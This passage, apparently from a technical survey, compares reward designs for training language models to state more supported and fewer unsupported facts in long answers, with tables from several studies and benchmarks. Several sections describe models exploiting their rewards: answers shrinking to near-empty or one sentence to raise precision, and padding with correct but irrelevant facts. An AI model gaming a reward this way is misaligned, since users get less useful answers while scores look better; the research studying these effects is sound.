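| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

The other model started at 19.4 factual sentences and ended at 8.6 with the support reward or 34.5 with the coverage reward. In early runs with the support reward, its answers shrank so quickly that Wang and colleagues had to penalize any that were too short to judge.

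The drop from 21.4% to 9.7% makes the coverage reward look worse than it was, because a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. If every sentence had the same independent chance of being supported, the untrained model's result would imply a chance of about 91%. At that rate, only 3% of 36-sentence answers would have no unsupported sentences. Wang and colleagues report that the share of supported claims changed much less than the other measures. The coverage reward seems mainly to have made the model write more at about the same accuracy, so it still added many unsupported sentences.

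Training with the combined reward improved both support and coverage over the untrained model. However, half of the training questions came with documents, and when the models wrote biographies from memory, almost no answers were free of errors, whichever reward was used. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how little the models know about the people, which this training doesn't change. Their measure also only counts answers with no errors at all, so it would miss a partial improvement.

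### Learning from a model's own answers

Earlier methods scored answers once, before training began. Amatya and colleagues describe one such method, FactTune (Tian and colleagues, 2023). FactTune had a model write several answers to each question, scored them with FActScore and paired more accurate answers with less accurate ones. It then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

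FLAME, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2024, also changed the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For factual questions, its examples were the model's own answers, because answers written by people may contain facts the model never learned. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports a 2024 finding by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues that fine-tuning on such unfamiliar facts can increase hallucination. This is probably because an example that gives the birth date of someone the model doesn't know about also trains it to supply dates it doesn't have. Fine-tuning a model on a list of its missing facts could therefore make its other answers worse.

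DPO can also accidentally train a model to write shorter answers instead of more accurate ones, because the more accurate answer in a pair tends to be shorter when it leaves out false statements. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper from Meta, therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%.

### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

The same researchers then scored new answers throughout training, with a reward that has three parts. If an answer makes $T$ factual claims and web search supports $F$ of them, the reward is

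$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu W$$

The first term is close to precision, and the second grows with the number of supported facts. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ control the importance of detail and relevance, respectively. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it also favours longer answers. One correct claim scores 0.50 on the first term, while ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98.

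A guess still has to be fairly safe to raise the reward. If its chance of being supported is $q$, the first term changes from $F/(T+1)$ to an expected $(F+q)/(T+2)$, which is an increase only if

$$q > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

With 30 supported claims out of 40, the break-even chance is 73% if detail has no weight, 72% if $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 65% if $\lambda$ is 0.1. F1 is much more lenient, since its break-even chance can't exceed 50%. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes a reward closer to F1, using the weighted harmonic mean of precision and checklist coverage. To discourage padding, the reward counts a statement towards precision only if it is correct and necessary.

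The training in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* had four steps:

1. Llama 4 wrote 7,000 questions that call for factual answers.
2. Llama 3.1 8B answered 3,000 of them ten times each, with a reasoning trace before each answer. The researchers then trained it to imitate the most precise of the ten.
3. For each of the other 4,000 questions, the model wrote four answers. A program split them into claims, checked these against search results and computed the rewards.
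4. Training made answers with above-average rewards for their question more likely, and the others less likely.

Step 3 was practical only because the researchers had cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Win rate |
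|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda$ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main model was trained for precision and relevance, with no separate weight on detail. It produced 23% more supported facts than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones. On biographies, the task closest to open-ended elicitation, supported facts rose from 10.3 to 14.8 and precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half of the claims were still unsupported.

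Rewarding precision alone made these answers less relevant. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The answers did not get shorter, possibly because of the 1 in the denominator.

The version with the largest weight on detail added 15.2 supported facts and 6.2 unsupported ones compared with the main model, so its marginal precision was about 71%, slightly above the main model's average. This is better than the usual result of asking for a longer answer, but its lower win rate suggests that some of the added facts were padding.

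### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five methods and found almost no improvement over the original model. The table shows their biography results except those for FactAlign, which were close to the original model's. KnowRL and FAITH use rewards designed for short questions.

| Method | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
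| Before training | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% |
| Three-part reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% |

FAITH has the highest precision only because its answers shrank to about one sentence. Amatya and colleagues tested the three-part reward with only a tenth of the published amount of training, and they adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Their results therefore don't refute the published gains, but nobody has fully reproduced those gains.

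FLAME did better in its original setup, with a 70-billion-parameter model. Its precision on biographies was 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. But a judge preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%, so the gain in precision seems to have reduced helpfulness.

The benefit may also depend on the model. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tried reinforcement learning with a similar check of claims against search results. This training raised a combined score for precision and detail from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the score for Qwen3 8B went from 65.6 to 65.2.

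### Penalizing any contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward, which is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen3 models in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

An empty answer would also earn the full reward, so something else must have kept the answers from shrinking. The training included a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour, and Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. Their reward also doesn't penalise claims that the documents neither confirm nor contradict, whereas Wang and colleagues' support reward counts them as failures. Allowing such claims preserves obscure truths, but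 it could also preserve inventions about obscure people, because few documents exist to contradict them.

### Training confidence fact by fact

In a long list, a model can abstain from one doubtful fact and keep the rest. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to write a list of claims with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each. The reward for the facts is

$$\sum_k (z_k - \varepsilon)$$

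where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if it is false. Their main version sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.6, so a true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6. A claim is then worth stating if it has more than a 60% chance of being true, the same threshold as with a fixed penalty of 1.5.

In this formula, setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 removes the penalty for false claims, so the model should guess as much as possible. Setting it to 1 removes the reward for true claims, so the model should say as little as the format allows. Liu and Wang found the best balance of precision and recall at 0.6, and lower recall at 1.

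They trained the confidence values separately. A second model corrected the confidence values in an answer without changing its claims, and they then used DPO to train the model to prefer the corrected version. When they instead rewarded truth and confidence together, about 95% of the stated values were above 0.9, because most claims were true by then and high confidence was usually rewarded.

After training, the final answer included only claims with a confidence of at least 0.8. On biographies, Llama 3.1 8B's precision rose from 45.7% to 65.9%, compared with 47.1% for the three-part reward. Liu and Wang report that recall on a separate set of questions stayed close to the original model's. Given one true and one false claim on the FactBench test, the true one still had the higher confidence only about 67% of the time. *LoVeC* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to state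 their confidence within long answers, which requires access to the model's weights.

Luo and colleagues instead labeled each step in the reasoning trace as reliable or unreliable by checking its claims against search results. They then had GPT-5 remove from the final answer any material that came from unreliable steps, and trained models to produce both the labels and the shortened answers. This raised the combined score from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3 14B. Training models to refuse whole answers lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 65.6 to 30.2.

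The Qwen3 models' final answers had 56% to 63% fewer tokens. Luo and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't compromise informativeness, but their score for detail is $\min(S/K, 1)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ the number expected. If $K$ is 20, an answer with 60 supported claims gets the same score as one with 20. This cap may suit a chatbot, but it could hide a large loss of facts for somebody who wants everything the model can state.

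None of this training can separate true facts from false ones if the model has too little information about them. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) proves a limit for random facts, such as birthdays. If a model scores every candidate statement and the scores can use $R$ nats of information about each fact, a threshold that accepts every true fact must also accept at least a share $e^{-R}$ of the false candidates. With three bits of information about a birthday, that share is one in eight, or about 45 of the 364 wrong dates. To avoid those errors, the model must reject some true facts.

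### Nine generations of GPT

Across the nine OpenAI models that Giordano and Razniewski compared, F1 rose from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, though it fell at GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Precision varied so little that recall can be estimated from F1. The recall figures in the table are estimates, except GPT-5.2's, which was reported.

| Model | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.135 | about 7% |
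| GPT-5 | 0.165 | about 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.417 | 27–29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.234 | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.443 | 30–31% |

Recall therefore grew about fourfold from the first model to the last without a collapse in precision. The number of unsupported facts probably grew too, because the lists must have become longer.

GPT-5's low recall is probably not due to missing knowledge, since it had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. Noisy reference triples can't explain its 9% recall either, because GPT-5.1 scored about three times as high against the same triples.

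GPT-5.2's precision of 87.7%, the highest of the nine, is the best evidence that its style became more cautious. If it had lost knowledge and kept writing as much, its precision should have fallen. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 also had higher precision and lower recall, although its stored knowledge was unchanged. However, GPT-5.2 could also have scored this way if it had lost knowledge and become better at leaving blanks. Researchers could test this by asking GPT-5.2 directly about facts that GPT-5.1 listed and GPT-5.2 left out.

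Larger models also tend to state more facts. In BeQu's main test, which Giordano and Razniewski ran in September and October 2026, F1 rose from 0.213 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.348 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.374 for Opus 4.6. Recall increased while precision stayed roughly constant. Across the ten open models, the correlation between F1 and the logarithm of model size was 0.81.

The same test gives recent hallucination rates for long lists. The last column divides the supported share by the contradicted share.

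| Model | Supported | Undecided | Contradicted | Supported facts per contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 92.8% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 8.9% | 6.7% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 27.2% | 8.8% | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 14.4% | 4 |

Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on F1, although GPT-5.4 has a lower rate of contradicted facts. That difference would be much larger if most of Gemini's undecided facts were false, but the benchmark can't show whether they are.

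### Short questions and long lists

Developers often test hallucination with short questions, but a model's behaviour on these can change a lot while its long answers stay much the same. Amatya and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on short questions and on prompts that call for long answers, before and after their shortened training with the three-part reward.

| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
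| Right answers on SimpleQA | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| No answer on SimpleQA | 81.2% | 41.4% |
| Supported claims per biography | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Unsupported claims per biography | 15.6 | 15.3 |

The biographies contained almost the same number of unsupported claims as before, even though a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer would suggest a serious increase in guessing. That score would fall from −12 to −48 per 100 questions.

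A method can also score better on short-answer questions but do worse on long answers. KnowRL's reward is 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. The developers' released model declines most SimpleQA questions, and its score rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, largely because the score leaves out refusals. When Amatya and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, its biographies became longer and their precision fell by seven points.

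Short questions also can't measure how far precision falls as a list grows, or whether the model stops when it runs out of facts. A developer who wants longer and more accurate lists would need to count the supported and unsupported facts in the lists themselves.
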